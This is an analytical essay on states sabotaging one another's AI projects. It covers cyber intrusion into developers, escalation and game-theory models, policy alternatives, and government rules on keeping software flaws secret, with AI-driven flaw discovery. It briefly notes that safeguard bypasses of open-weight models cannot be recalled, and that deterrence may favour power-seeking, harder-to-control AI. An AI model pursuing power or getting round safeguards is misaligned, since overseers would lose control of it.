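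Healey and Snyder also distinguish two kinds of cyber rivalry. In a balanced competition, neither side expects to dominate, so each can accept small losses. In a competition for dominance, a side that gives way loses a lot, so each has reason to take greater risks before it submits. Most spying over the past three decades has been closer to the first kind. A race to superintelligence would be closer to the second if leaders believed the winner would gain a permanent advantage.

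### Standing access to an AI developer

Standing access to an AI project would mean keeping a hidden presence in the networks of the developer, its cloud provider or the companies that supply its power and cooling. The intruder would have to renew this access whenever the developer moved to a new data centre or replaced its software. Hendrycks advises the United States to develop cyberattacks against foreign data centres, which would probably require years of such work unless AI makes it possible to break in reliably shortly before an attack.

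A foreign agency that broke in only to learn whether a developer was testing its models properly could still disrupt the developer's work if the developer found the intrusion. If the intruder had reached the training systems, engineers would have reason to distrust every checkpoint saved since the break-in. They could pause to check them, which would cause a delay the agency never intended. Under pressure from a rival, they might skip the checks and continue with a model they no longer had good reason to trust.

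The timing of the discovery would affect how leaders interpret it. If engineers found the intruder two years before a project was likely to produce superintelligence, the government could remove it, complain and tighten security. If they found it a few weeks before the developer planned to hand its research over to AI systems, leaders might conclude that an attack was about to begin, and retaliate or hurry to finish before it came. Advocates of MAIM expect threats of sabotage to matter most at this stage, so rivals would have the strongest reason to be inside the network when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

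An intruder's location can hint at its purpose. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* notes that attackers are more likely than spies to enter the systems that control industrial equipment, although this is not a reliable rule. An intruder reading a safety team's messages would therefore look less threatening than one in a data centre's cooling controls. A government that only wanted to watch a project could stay out of those controls and the training systems, and require the president's approval for any exception.

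## Whether sabotage makes war and racing more likely

Sabotage could lead to war if the victim retaliates or if a government attacks in response to a false alarm. It could also speed up AI development if each side hurries to finish before the other can interfere. In March 2025, the month the MAIM proposal appeared, researchers at RAND warned about the risk of war.

### The hair-trigger objection

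Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the United States and China would each struggle to know when the other's AI work had reached a critical point. Each would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Small chances of error add up in such a standoff. If intelligence agencies raise ten serious alarms a year, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of leading to an attack, the chance of at least one attack is about 5 per cent in one year and 22 per cent over five years.

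In his later essay, Mazarr adds that the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He is probably right about destroying a whole national industry, but MAIM requires less. To stop one training run, a saboteur might need to disable only a few sites, as Ukraine did to Yandex in wartime. The number of targets would grow if American companies dispersed their work, as Mazarr recommends.

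Mazarr also calls the doctrine profoundly destabilising, even though he thinks neither country could carry out the threat. Both can be true if leaders misjudge what an attack would achieve, since a capability too weak to stop a determined rival can still frighten it.

Mazarr's comparison with the Cold War is harder to answer. In his account, peace held because neither superpower could win by striking first, since the other would still have enough missiles to retaliate. Under MAIM, the first strike is supposed to work. He adds that if a country reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes, it could then prevent any attack. This gives the rival a reason to strike early and the leading country a reason to hurry.

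### Whether the race itself is to blame

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race itself. They regard a bid for total dominance as the coercive act and sabotage as self-defence. They argue that rational states cannot avoid escalation without cooperation, so they compare MAIM with a world in which states attack one another's projects without any agreed structure, and they expect MAIM to be safer.

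Critics should compare MAIM with the alternative, but the comparison could favour either side. Suppose threats of sabotage discourage enough risky projects to cut serious alarms from ten a year to five. If preparations for sabotage also triple the chance that an alarm leads to an attack, from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, the yearly risk of an attack rises from about 5 to about 7 per cent. If they raise that chance to only 0.8 per cent, the yearly risk falls to about 4 per cent.

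*Against racing to AGI* considers both dangers without deciding which is greater. It notes that a race also increases the risk of nuclear war, for example by leaving less time to negotiate limits or calm a crisis. But it describes how deterrence could fail too. A government might wrongly believe that its rival was training its most advanced model in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival had started hiding its work, and fire missiles at the building to keep its threats credible. It adds that MAIM works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it, and that there may always be someone who does not.

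Some evidence from games supports Hendrycks and Khoja. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies racing to develop advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that teams playing governments sometimes use military action when they think they are falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers published this finding before the MAIM proposal appeared, so the players did not get the idea from it. However, players do not face the consequences of a real war.

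Beliefs about the benefits of winning also affect how players behave. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which participants advised a simulated US National Security Advisor during an AI crisis. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

Governments do not yet seem to share that sense of emergency. Mazarr reports that American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead, while most Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. CNAS found in August 2026 that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but was not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. If these accounts are right, Hendrycks and Khoja may be describing a hostility that has yet to develop, and a public doctrine of sabotage could help bring it about. Hendrycks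 and Khoja would answer that governments will change their minds once they understand the technology, and that it is safer to agree on rules before then.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views about when the danger is greatest. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger comes from a long period before AGI in which states are unsure what their rivals can do, so faster and more open development might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the danger is speed, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. On Brundage's view, a year's delay from sabotage would allow more time for precautions, but on Kreps's view it would add another year in which a government could misread its rival. Sabotage also makes development less open, which would worry Kreps even if it caused no delay.

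### When a preventive war would pay

War is a much larger step than sabotage. Burdette and Demelash think a preventive war over AGI is unlikely. They assume rapid progress towards AGI and ask which political conditions would tempt a state to attack. A simple calculation shows why several conditions have to coincide.

Let *p* be the chance that a rival will gain a decisive advantage from AI and use it to threaten the state's survival. Let *S* be the loss if it does, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent it, and *C* the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. A government that goes by expected value will attack only if

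*s* × *p* × *S* > *C*

The probability *p* combines three beliefs: that AI can provide such an advantage, that the rival is on course to get it, and that the rival would want to use it this way. Suppose the government puts these at 50, 50 and 40 per cent, each given the ones before it. Then *p* is 0.1. If *S* is 1,000 and an attack has a 50 per cent chance of success, attacking is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 50. If a nuclear war would also be a loss of 1,000, a 10 per cent risk of one makes *C* at least 100, so the government does not attack.

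If the government becomes more confident and assigns the three beliefs probabilities of 80, 80 and 60 per cent, *p* rises to 0.384. The attack is then worth 192, and the government would risk nuclear war.

James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives reasons to keep the first belief low. He doubts that AGI would allow a reliable first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could never test such a complex operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, vary its procedures unpredictably or keep vital systems off computer networks. So even a country with far better AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Karl Mueller, who also worked on the March 2025 critique, points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so fear that a rival is close to achieving such a first strike could lead them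 to attack even if it is impossible.

A state may be more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's, partly because a state that already has AGI knows the technology works. It may also think that AGI makes an attack more likely to succeed (*s*) and less costly (*C*). Its leaders may find it easier to imagine losing a monopoly they can see than a competitor winning in the future.

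Sabotage needs much less justification than war because the attacker loses less. If a quiet cyberattack had the same even chance of success but the attacker lost only 10, it would be worthwhile whenever *p* was above 2 per cent. Sabotage could therefore be frequent even if preventive war is unlikely. Each operation carries some risk of retaliation, and a series of operations might lead to a war that the government that started it would never have chosen.

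The same calculation gives defenders of sabotage one good argument. A frightened government that can't sabotage its rival's project must either accept it or attack it by force. If it can quietly delay the project, it may be willing to wait. Better means of sabotage could therefore make war less likely when leaders would otherwise attack, but could raise the risk when they would otherwise do nothing.

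### Mutual sabotage as a game

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the competition between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither did so. Root finds that mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but that the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage, where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

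The matrix below shows the structure of such a game, with A's payoff listed first in each cell and B's second. The numbers come from the prisoner's dilemma in *Against racing to AGI*, which uses them for decisions about racing. They are not Root's estimates, and the basic result depends only on their order.

| | B leaves A alone | B sabotages A |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves B alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
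| **A sabotages B** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B leaves A alone, A gets a payoff of 4 by sabotaging B and 3 by holding back. If B sabotages A, A gets 2 by doing the same and 0 by holding back. A therefore sabotages in either case, and so does B. Both end up with 2, although each would have had 3 if both had held back.

Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can make cooperation possible, because a player who cheats can expect punishment in later rounds. Suppose each side holds back until the other commits sabotage, then retaliates in every later round. The side that sabotages first gains 1 immediately (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in each later round (2 instead of 3). Cooperation can then last if each side values the next round at least half as much as the current one.

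This remedy works badly for AI. A victim that mistakes sabotage for a software fault will not punish anyone, and a state that expects superintelligence to settle the contest may not care about later rounds. Root finds that repeated play, the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes all increase the incentive to compete in his setting.

He then adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse of AI, systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and the spread of dangerous models. These risks could create conditions for cooperation. For example, each act of sabotage might increase the danger to both sides by an amount *k*, for instance if the victim hides its project and does less safety testing. A lone saboteur would then get 4 − *k*, its victim −*k*, and each side 2 − 2*k* if both commit sabotage.

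Each side still prefers sabotage if *k* is less than 1 and restraint if it is more than 2, whatever the other does. Between 1 and 2, each side wants to do what it expects the other to do. At *k* = 1.5, for example, a state will hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. In this range, the outcome depends on trust, and the discovery of a foreign intruder in a data centre could be enough to move both sides from restraint to sabotage.

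The safety case for sabotage assumes the opposite sign for *k*. If the target is a reckless project that endangers everyone, stopping it makes both sides safer, including the side that loses its project. With *k* = −1, each side gets 4 from mutual sabotage, more than the 3 it gets if they leave each other alone. Game theory cannot determine which sign is right, because that depends on whether sabotage removes more danger than the reaction to it creates, which could vary by project.

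Two other analyses examine how fast countries choose to develop AI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with fewer precautions. Exactly one country develops AGI, but the other also benefits from adopting it. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste, both countries tend to speed up. When the perceived risks are greater, they may still speed up, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) goes further and argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

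Each of these results depends on what the players stand to lose, so they conflict less than they appear to. Root's single game describes governments that mainly fear falling behind. Mutual restraint is easier to sustain when governments fear a shared catastrophe. Evidence that persuades both governments of that danger could therefore make sabotage less tempting, even if neither trusts the other's motives.

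### How threats of sabotage change the speed of a race

*Against racing to AGI* includes trying to slow down competitors in its definition of racing. By that definition, a country that sabotages its rival and keeps developing AI at full speed is racing. The paper treats MAIM differently because mutual deterrence would slow both sides.

The paper revises the payoffs in its prisoner's dilemma to reflect the dangers and likely benefits of racing. A state now gets 3 if both sides hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But with these payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so even a slight suspicion that the rival will race is a reason to race. The paper warns against relying on the exact numbers, and argues that a state that holds back can make its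 rival less likely to race.

A working threat of sabotage could improve these incentives by lowering the payoff for racing alone and making it safer to hold back. If the payoff for holding back while a rival races rose from 0 to 2, a state would do better to hold back even then.

The resulting delay could be valuable. In the paper's example, a race doubles the speed of development, so safety researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. Legislation and international agreements also take time, and better AI cannot speed them up indefinitely. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a developer preparing for sabotage has less money for research because it must spend some on protection.

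The effect reverses if a developer thinks speed is its best protection. If a project faces a 5 per cent chance of fatal sabotage every month, it has a 29 per cent chance of surviving for 24 months (0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29). If its managers cut safety testing and finish in 18 months, the chance rises to 40 per cent. They would have this reason to hurry even if no competitor were close behind.

Much therefore depends on what triggers the sabotage. A constant threat to every advanced project rewards developers for moving quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja's idea of threatening only especially risky methods would avoid this, but it requires saboteurs to recognise safer methods and leave them alone. If developers expect an attack whatever they do, the threat gives them no reason to choose a safer method.

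A developer that fears sabotage will tell fewer people about its methods and test results, so outside researchers will be less likely to find dangerous flaws. *Against racing to AGI* warns that such secrecy also weakens public debate and accountability. Companies may have to move staff from safety to security, or accept military control in return for protection. Governments can reduce these harms by giving outside inspectors secure access, but those inspectors could learn how to attack the project.

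Deterrence could also make AI systems more dangerous. States may want systems that can monitor a rival, defend against it and put pressure on it. *Against racing to AGI* argues that this would encourage developers to build power-seeking systems, which could be harder to control. It is unclear how much of this would be due to deterrence, since according to the paper states are likely to train AI to favour their own interests anyway.

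The paper concludes that deterrence deserves further study, especially if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seems imminent. It predicts that any benefit would be temporary and leaves open whether deterrence would reduce the overall risk from AI. Its main recommendation is international cooperation backed by enforcement.

### What the August 2026 report asks Washington to prepare

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* starts from a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists. It divides the competition into four phases:

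1. Both countries are pursuing AGI.
2. One is about to reach it.
3. One has it and the other does not.
4. Both have it.

The phases may overlap. According to the report, AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A country would have to turn it into economic growth, influence over information or new military capabilities, at a cost that made AGI better than other options. AGI could also change the balance of power through its political effects or through a large-scale loss of control.

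Two of its nine recommendations, the exercise on intervening to stop China from developing AGI and the preparations to copy or steal the technology, bear directly on sabotage. The exercise would not commit anyone to an attack, and officials who had to choose a target, predict how long an attack would delay China and plan for Chinese retaliation might decide against intervention. But they might also become used to an option they had barely considered, and Chinese officials could read the exercise as preparation for an attack.

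The purpose of an operation to keep China from getting AGI would depend on whether the United States already had it. If it did, the operation would defend an American monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash consider the more likely motive for war. If neither country had AGI and China was about to reach it, the purpose would be to prevent a Chinese monopoly. An exercise that included both cases would show whether officials were responding to the danger of the Chinese project or to the possible loss of an American lead.

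Theft comes in the third phase, when China has AGI and the United States does not. It would be less violent than a strike, but it would not help if the Chinese system were uncontrollable.

CNAS also recommends talks on AI with China and with American allies. It accepts that rivalry and coordination will remain in tension, and wants policymakers to manage both. In May 2026 the Chinese and American leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. States often negotiate with governments they spy on, but doing both would become much harder if China discovered an American attempt to steal its most advanced model while the two sides were discussing how to keep such models safe.

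The remaining recommendations are less provocative. They include keeping American technology from aiding China's AI development, offering other countries AI compatible with democracy, and softening the effects of AGI on American society. The US government could carry out most of them without deciding whether to prepare for sabotage.

### Alternatives to threatening sabotage

A country that fears an attack on its AI projects has options besides threatening its rivals' projects. Mueller describes three ways to prevent such an attack: make it likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or give the rival less reason to attempt it. Retaliation works poorly against an unidentified saboteur, so several proposals rely on protecting projects, reassuring rivals, or both.

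Mazarr calls his version "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing so that it did not fall far behind. Most importantly, it would prepare society to withstand AI-related attacks and accidents, including through better protection for infrastructure and the ability to keep working when systems fail.

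He bases this strategy on the view that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields. Biology and strategic decision-making, for example, may be too unpredictable for even a very intelligent system to master quickly. New discoveries will also take time to test and turn into products. No single step would give one country complete dominance, and neither country would have a clear reason to launch a preventive war. The more immediate danger would be a series of smaller emergencies, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen.

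Advocates of MAIM would reject this premise. If fully automated AI research turned a small lead into a very large one within months, a strategy designed for gradual change could fail when states needed it most. Mazarr concedes that a single clear threshold could change how governments behave, and that their beliefs matter as much as the facts. The promise not to attack that he proposes would also be hard to verify, since the intelligence gathering he recommends could require access that would also be useful for sabotage.

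Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, put more emphasis on survival. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI development takes and to keep as many options open as possible, not to win the race or slow it down. A related argument from RAND in July 2026 is that even modest advantages in resilience could let a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI pull ahead later. Leaders who believed this would have less reason to panic about coming second.

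Resilience and MAIM conflict over whether to protect data centres. MAIM depends on leaving them exposed, whereas Mazarr wants to disperse and harden them so that a first strike will fail. The two approaches conflict less over the rest of society, because a power grid that can survive a cyberattack, or a hospital that can work without computers, does little to help a country dominate its rivals. Governments could strengthen such services first, which would give protection against a runaway AI or a criminal group as well as a foreign state.

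The Rideout strategy's main safety weakness is that it does not slow AI development. Resilience may limit the damage from a reckless project, but it does not prevent one. If a loss of control could cause human extinction, no amount of preparation for ordinary disasters would be enough.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if powerful AI made this easy. Its reassurances would have to cover private companies too, because foreign governments may see no real difference between them and the state. Chinese military researchers, for example, regularly linked Google DeepMind's abilities to American power.

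One option is what political scientists call tying hands, which means making a promise that would be damaging to break. A president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, putting the nation's reputation at risk if the promise proved false. Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, measures that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival.

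The main obstacle is the "power-shift problem". A promise that is credible today may not be credible after AI has made one country much stronger. Suppose the United States would lose 20 points of reputation by breaking a promise. If coercing a rival would gain it only 10 points, it has reason to keep its word. If a decisive advantage raises the gain to 500, the promise means very little, and an aggressive government could have made it while waiting for that advantage. The people in charge may also change, or want different things once they have more power.

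Restraint is easier to demonstrate when rivals are uncertain. In the earlier example, a government with beliefs of 80, 80 and 60 per cent put the gain from an attack at 192 and the loss at 100. The 60 per cent was its estimate of the chance that the rival would use its advantage to threaten the government's survival. If reassurance halves that estimate, the gain falls to 96 and the government no longer attacks. The rival's promise of restraint therefore does not have to be fully convincing, and it may not have to last forever if the government expects to catch up.

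A government that keeps hidden access to its rival's data centres so that it can sabotage them cannot easily persuade the rival that it would use a decisive advantage with restraint. It could limit the damage to trust by only observing from outside in normal times, but it would then be less able to carry out sabotage at short notice. Leaders who want both the rival's trust and the ability to sabotage have to decide how much trust to risk for a capability they may never use.

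## Keeping software flaws secret in systems everyone uses

Preparing to sabotage a rival's AI project can weaken a country's own security as well as its rival's trust. Many intrusions depend on a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. An agency that finds one can tell the software's maker, which can then patch it. Alternatively, the agency can keep the flaw secret and use it to enter foreign networks. But if AI companies at home run the same software, they stay exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

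### What rival AI developers share

American and Chinese developers build their models with many of the same components.

| Component | What it does | What rivals share |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning libraries | Supply the basic operations for building and training a model | PyTorch, which began at Meta and is free to use |
| Chip drivers and firmware | Let other software control the chips | Nvidia's software, wherever its chips run |
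| Cluster management | Divides work among thousands of machines | Linux, Kubernetes and Slurm |
| Open-weight models | Give developers a published model to build on | Models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which American companies can download |

Rival AI projects use only some of the same systems. Huawei supplies its own drivers and software with its AI chips, Google trains models on chips of its own design, and every large developer writes private code. A flaw in Huawei's drivers would expose few American data centres, so an American agency could keep it secret with little harm to security at home.

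A flaw in a component that everyone uses is a bigger problem for the United States than for China. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified, and China about 15 per cent. If the same share of each country's computing power relied on the flawed component, the flaw would expose about five times as much computing power in the United States as in China.

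If someone finds a way around an open-weight model's safeguards, it works on every copy, and the publisher cannot recall copies already downloaded.

### How the US government decides

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide which software flaws to keep secret. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The Trump administration published the VEP's charter in November 2017. Dark Reading (2017) described this as a response to demands for openness after hacking tools leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA).

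An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which informs the others. Ten bodies sit on the review board: the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the CIA. They weigh four kinds of interest:

- **Defence:** how many people use the product, how easily others could find and exploit the flaw, and whether users would install a patch.
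- **Operations:** how useful the flaw is for spying, police work or military action, and whether there is another way to get the same result.
- **Commerce:** what would happen to American companies if the public learned that the government had known.
- **Foreign relations:** how other countries would react.

The board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't. It reconsiders each flaw it has kept secret every year. It can also compromise, for example by advising users how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

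Some flaws do not go through this review. The government may have promised a foreign partner or a private seller not to disclose a flaw. An agency may also buy a tool without learning how it works, so the board has nothing to assess. In 2016 the FBI gave this reason for not submitting the method a contractor used to unlock an iPhone after the San Bernardino shooting.

The public learns little about the results. Officials used to say that the NSA disclosed more than 90 per cent of the flaws it found, but outsiders could not check this or judge how dangerous the rest were. In the first official count, released in early 2025, the government said it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten that the board had considered in earlier years. It did not say how many it had kept secret.

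Rob Joyce, who in 2017 ran the White House process for deciding which flaws to keep secret, thought the government might need to keep some for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017). A secret foreign AI project would fit that description.

### The British and Chinese rules

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its own process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws in 2018. Officials start from the presumption that disclosure is in the national interest, so anyone who wants to keep a flaw secret has to justify it. If a technical panel cannot agree, the decision goes to a board whose chair usually comes from GCHQ's defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre. An independent commissioner reviews how the agency applies the process. Exceptions to the process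 include flaws in products that their makers no longer support and flaws that an ally has already put through a similar review.

Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. The same rules bar researchers from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A 2023 Atlantic Council study found that the companies' reports reach bodies linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

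The American and British processes mainly cover flaws that government agencies find or buy, whereas the Chinese rule also gives the state access to flaws that companies find. Chinese intelligence may therefore learn of a flaw before the software's maker has fixed it. But the maker still has to issue a patch, so the rule gives the state many flaws that it can use only briefly. The rule is no guide to how many longer-lasting flaws China's own hackers keep. All three countries, along with other UN member states, have endorsed a non-binding norm that encourages responsible reporting of flaws, but none of the three has stopped keeping some secret.

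### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. In 2017 the *Washington Post* reported that the agency had used it for more than five years. Former officials told the newspaper that the tool produced exceptional intelligence, and that some of their colleagues had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish stolen NSA tools. The agency warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March 2017. The group released EternalBlue a month later, and two large attacks followed:

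- **WannaCry** began on 12 May. This ransomware, which the United States and Britain attribute to North Korea, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. England's National Health Service had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the British government put the cost to the service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage ran from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion.
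- **NotPetya** began on 27 June. Western governments attribute it to Russian military intelligence. It was aimed at Ukraine but spread around the world, and a White House assessment put the damage at about $10 billion. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million and the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million.

Defenders of the NSA can point out that a patch was available before both attacks and that many victims had not installed it. NotPetya also spread by stealing passwords, so EternalBlue was not responsible for all the damage. Even so, earlier disclosure would have given users more than five years to install the patch instead of two months.

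An agency can also expose a hacking tool by using it. The security company Symantec found in 2019 that a hacking group, which others have linked to China, had started using versions of NSA tools in March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have copied them after observing an NSA attack. Engineers at a Chinese AI company who catch an intruder could likewise learn how to break into an American one.

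### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Even if an agency keeps a flaw perfectly secret, somebody else may discover it. In 2017, two groups of researchers tried to measure how often this happens.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND examined a private collection of zero-days from 2002 to 2016. Outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent of them within a year and 40 per cent within 14 years, CyberScoop reported. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, which suggested that keeping a flaw secret was fairly safe. But Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted that the collection was small and perhaps unusual. Rediscovery is also hard to count when a foreign intelligence agency finds the same flaw and keeps it secret too.

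A few months later, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) published a higher estimate in *Taking Stock*. Their original version put rediscovery within a year at 15 to 20 per cent for Android, Chrome and Firefox, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. After acknowledging mistakes in their data, they lowered the overall rate to 12.7 per cent, ranging from 10.8 per cent for Chrome to 21.9 per cent for Android. They counted flaws reported to software makers, which may be easier to find than the ones an intelligence agency keeps secret.

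Small differences in the yearly rate matter a great deal to an agency that keeps several flaws. If others independently find each flaw with probability *r* in a year, the chance that they find at least one of ten is

1 − (1 − *r*)¹⁰

| Yearly rediscovery rate | At least one of ten flaws found within a year | One flaw found within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 46% | 27% |
| 20% | 89% | 67% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 97% |

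The 6 per cent rate is close to RAND's estimate, and 20 per cent is the top of the range that Herr and colleagues first published. The 50 per cent rate is hypothetical and illustrates what could happen if AI made rediscovery much faster.

### What AI has done to the search for flaws

When researchers made the 2017 estimates, people did most of the searching for flaws. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that AI systems found 18 zero-days in widely used open-source software during the final of a US government contest in August 2025. Keeping source code private offers limited protection. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) describes AI agents that worked without source code and found 39 zero-days in Windows components, including eight in drivers that run in the core of the operating system. The researchers reported all 39 to Microsoft.

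Software makers are fixing flaws at a record rate. Claims Journal's *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026* (2026) reports that Oracle patched 1,449 flaws in its July update, compared with 309 a year earlier. A recent Chrome update fixed 433 flaws, 401 of which Google found itself, while an equivalent update the year before fixed 11. The US National Vulnerability Database recorded 45,207 flaws by late July, almost as many as in all of 2025.

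AI did not cause every increase in patched flaws. Microsoft's April 2026 release of security patches was its second largest ever, but the company said it did not yet reflect a significant rise in flaws found by AI, according to Recorded Future's *AI Hype vs. Reality*.

Finding a flaw is often quicker than fixing it. For an August 2026 investigation that Techdirt republished, ProPublica obtained internal Microsoft records about the company's use of Claude Mythos Preview. In April alone the model found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, a program for sharing documents. Microsoft planned to fix these before turning to about 300 moderate ones. Vinh Nguyen, an adviser to Anthropic and former NSA official, warned that an attacker can combine several minor flaws into a serious one. By mid-May Microsoft had not patched most of the critical and important flaws Mythos found across its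 popular products.

So far this has not led to a measured surge in attacks. Claims Journal found that the number of flaws the US government lists as exploited had not risen by July. But attackers have become faster. The security company Recorded Future estimated that they took an average of 24 hours to exploit a flaw in 2026, down from 72 hours in 2025. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that Google caught criminals preparing a mass attack with a zero-day exploit, which Google believes they built with AI.

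In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence about rediscovery. They work for AISLE, a company whose AI tools had found 95 flaws in eight well-known projects. They gave ten cheaper models the vulnerable code without describing the flaws. After four attempts at each flaw, the best model had found 65 of the 95, and an open-weight DeepSeek model, which anyone can download, had found 62. An agency therefore cannot assume that only a few governments could find the same flaws it has found.

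The test probably exaggerates how easily others would find a retained flaw. The models knew which files to examine, and another AI system had already found every flaw in the set. The models also did worse on programs written in C, a language common in operating systems and drivers. The median model found only 14 of the 45 flaws in those programs. Flaws in chip drivers may therefore remain secret longer than flaws in websites.

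### What faster discovery means for a saboteur

Faster discovery shortens the useful life of a flaw that a state keeps secret, but it does not necessarily make attackers more likely to find the flaw before the software's maker does. Suppose makers find such flaws at a rate of 0.15 a year and attackers at a rate of 0.05. A flaw then lasts an average of 1 / (0.15 + 0.05) = 5 years before either finds it, and attackers find it first a quarter of the time. If AI makes both searches four times faster, the average falls to 15 months, but attackers still find the flaw first a quarter of the time. If AI speeds up the makers' search more than the attackers', attackers find it first less often.

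If an operation takes two years to prepare, the chance that nobody else finds the flaw in that time drops from 67 to 20 per cent. The VEP's annual review would also be too slow, since others would find 55 per cent of retained flaws within a year of the board's decision.

*AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Matthew Green expects software makers to use AI to remove the flaws that government hackers depend on. For now, agencies might respond by finding a new flaw when they need one instead of keeping old ones in reserve. A state that could do this reliably would lose little by disclosing the flaws it had already found. But if software became much harder to break into, each remaining flaw would be more valuable, and agencies would have more reason to keep it secret.

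A board that discusses flaws one at a time may also be unable to keep up with the rate of discovery. Mythos found 231 serious flaws in one Microsoft product in a month, about six times as many as the US government disclosed in all of 2023. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that this increase requires changes to the VEP.

The US government has concentrated on getting flaws fixed. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for sharing and patching flaws found by AI (Hale 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Experts told Geller (2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*) that the government's promises were overblown but that the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first. An executive order signed in June sets up classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities,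 run partly by the NSA. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, noted that the order does not explain how defenders should learn of flaws found by AI.

### The case for keeping flaws, and for disclosing them

Supporters of keeping flaws secret argue that a state that discloses every flaw it finds may lose access to the projects that worry it most. If the NSA reports a flaw in PyTorch, a reckless Chinese developer can install the patch as easily as a careful American one. Losing access would hinder sabotage and also spying, including attempts to learn whether a developer is ignoring safety warnings.

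Agencies have other ways in, however. According to *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, only about 31 per cent of breaches in 2026 started with a software flaw. Joyce himself said in 2016, when he led the NSA's hacking unit, that large networks usually had easier and less risky ways in than zero-days. These include stolen passwords and flaws the victim has failed to patch. The best-protected AI developers would leave fewer such openings, so the case for keeping a zero-day secret is strongest when they are the target.

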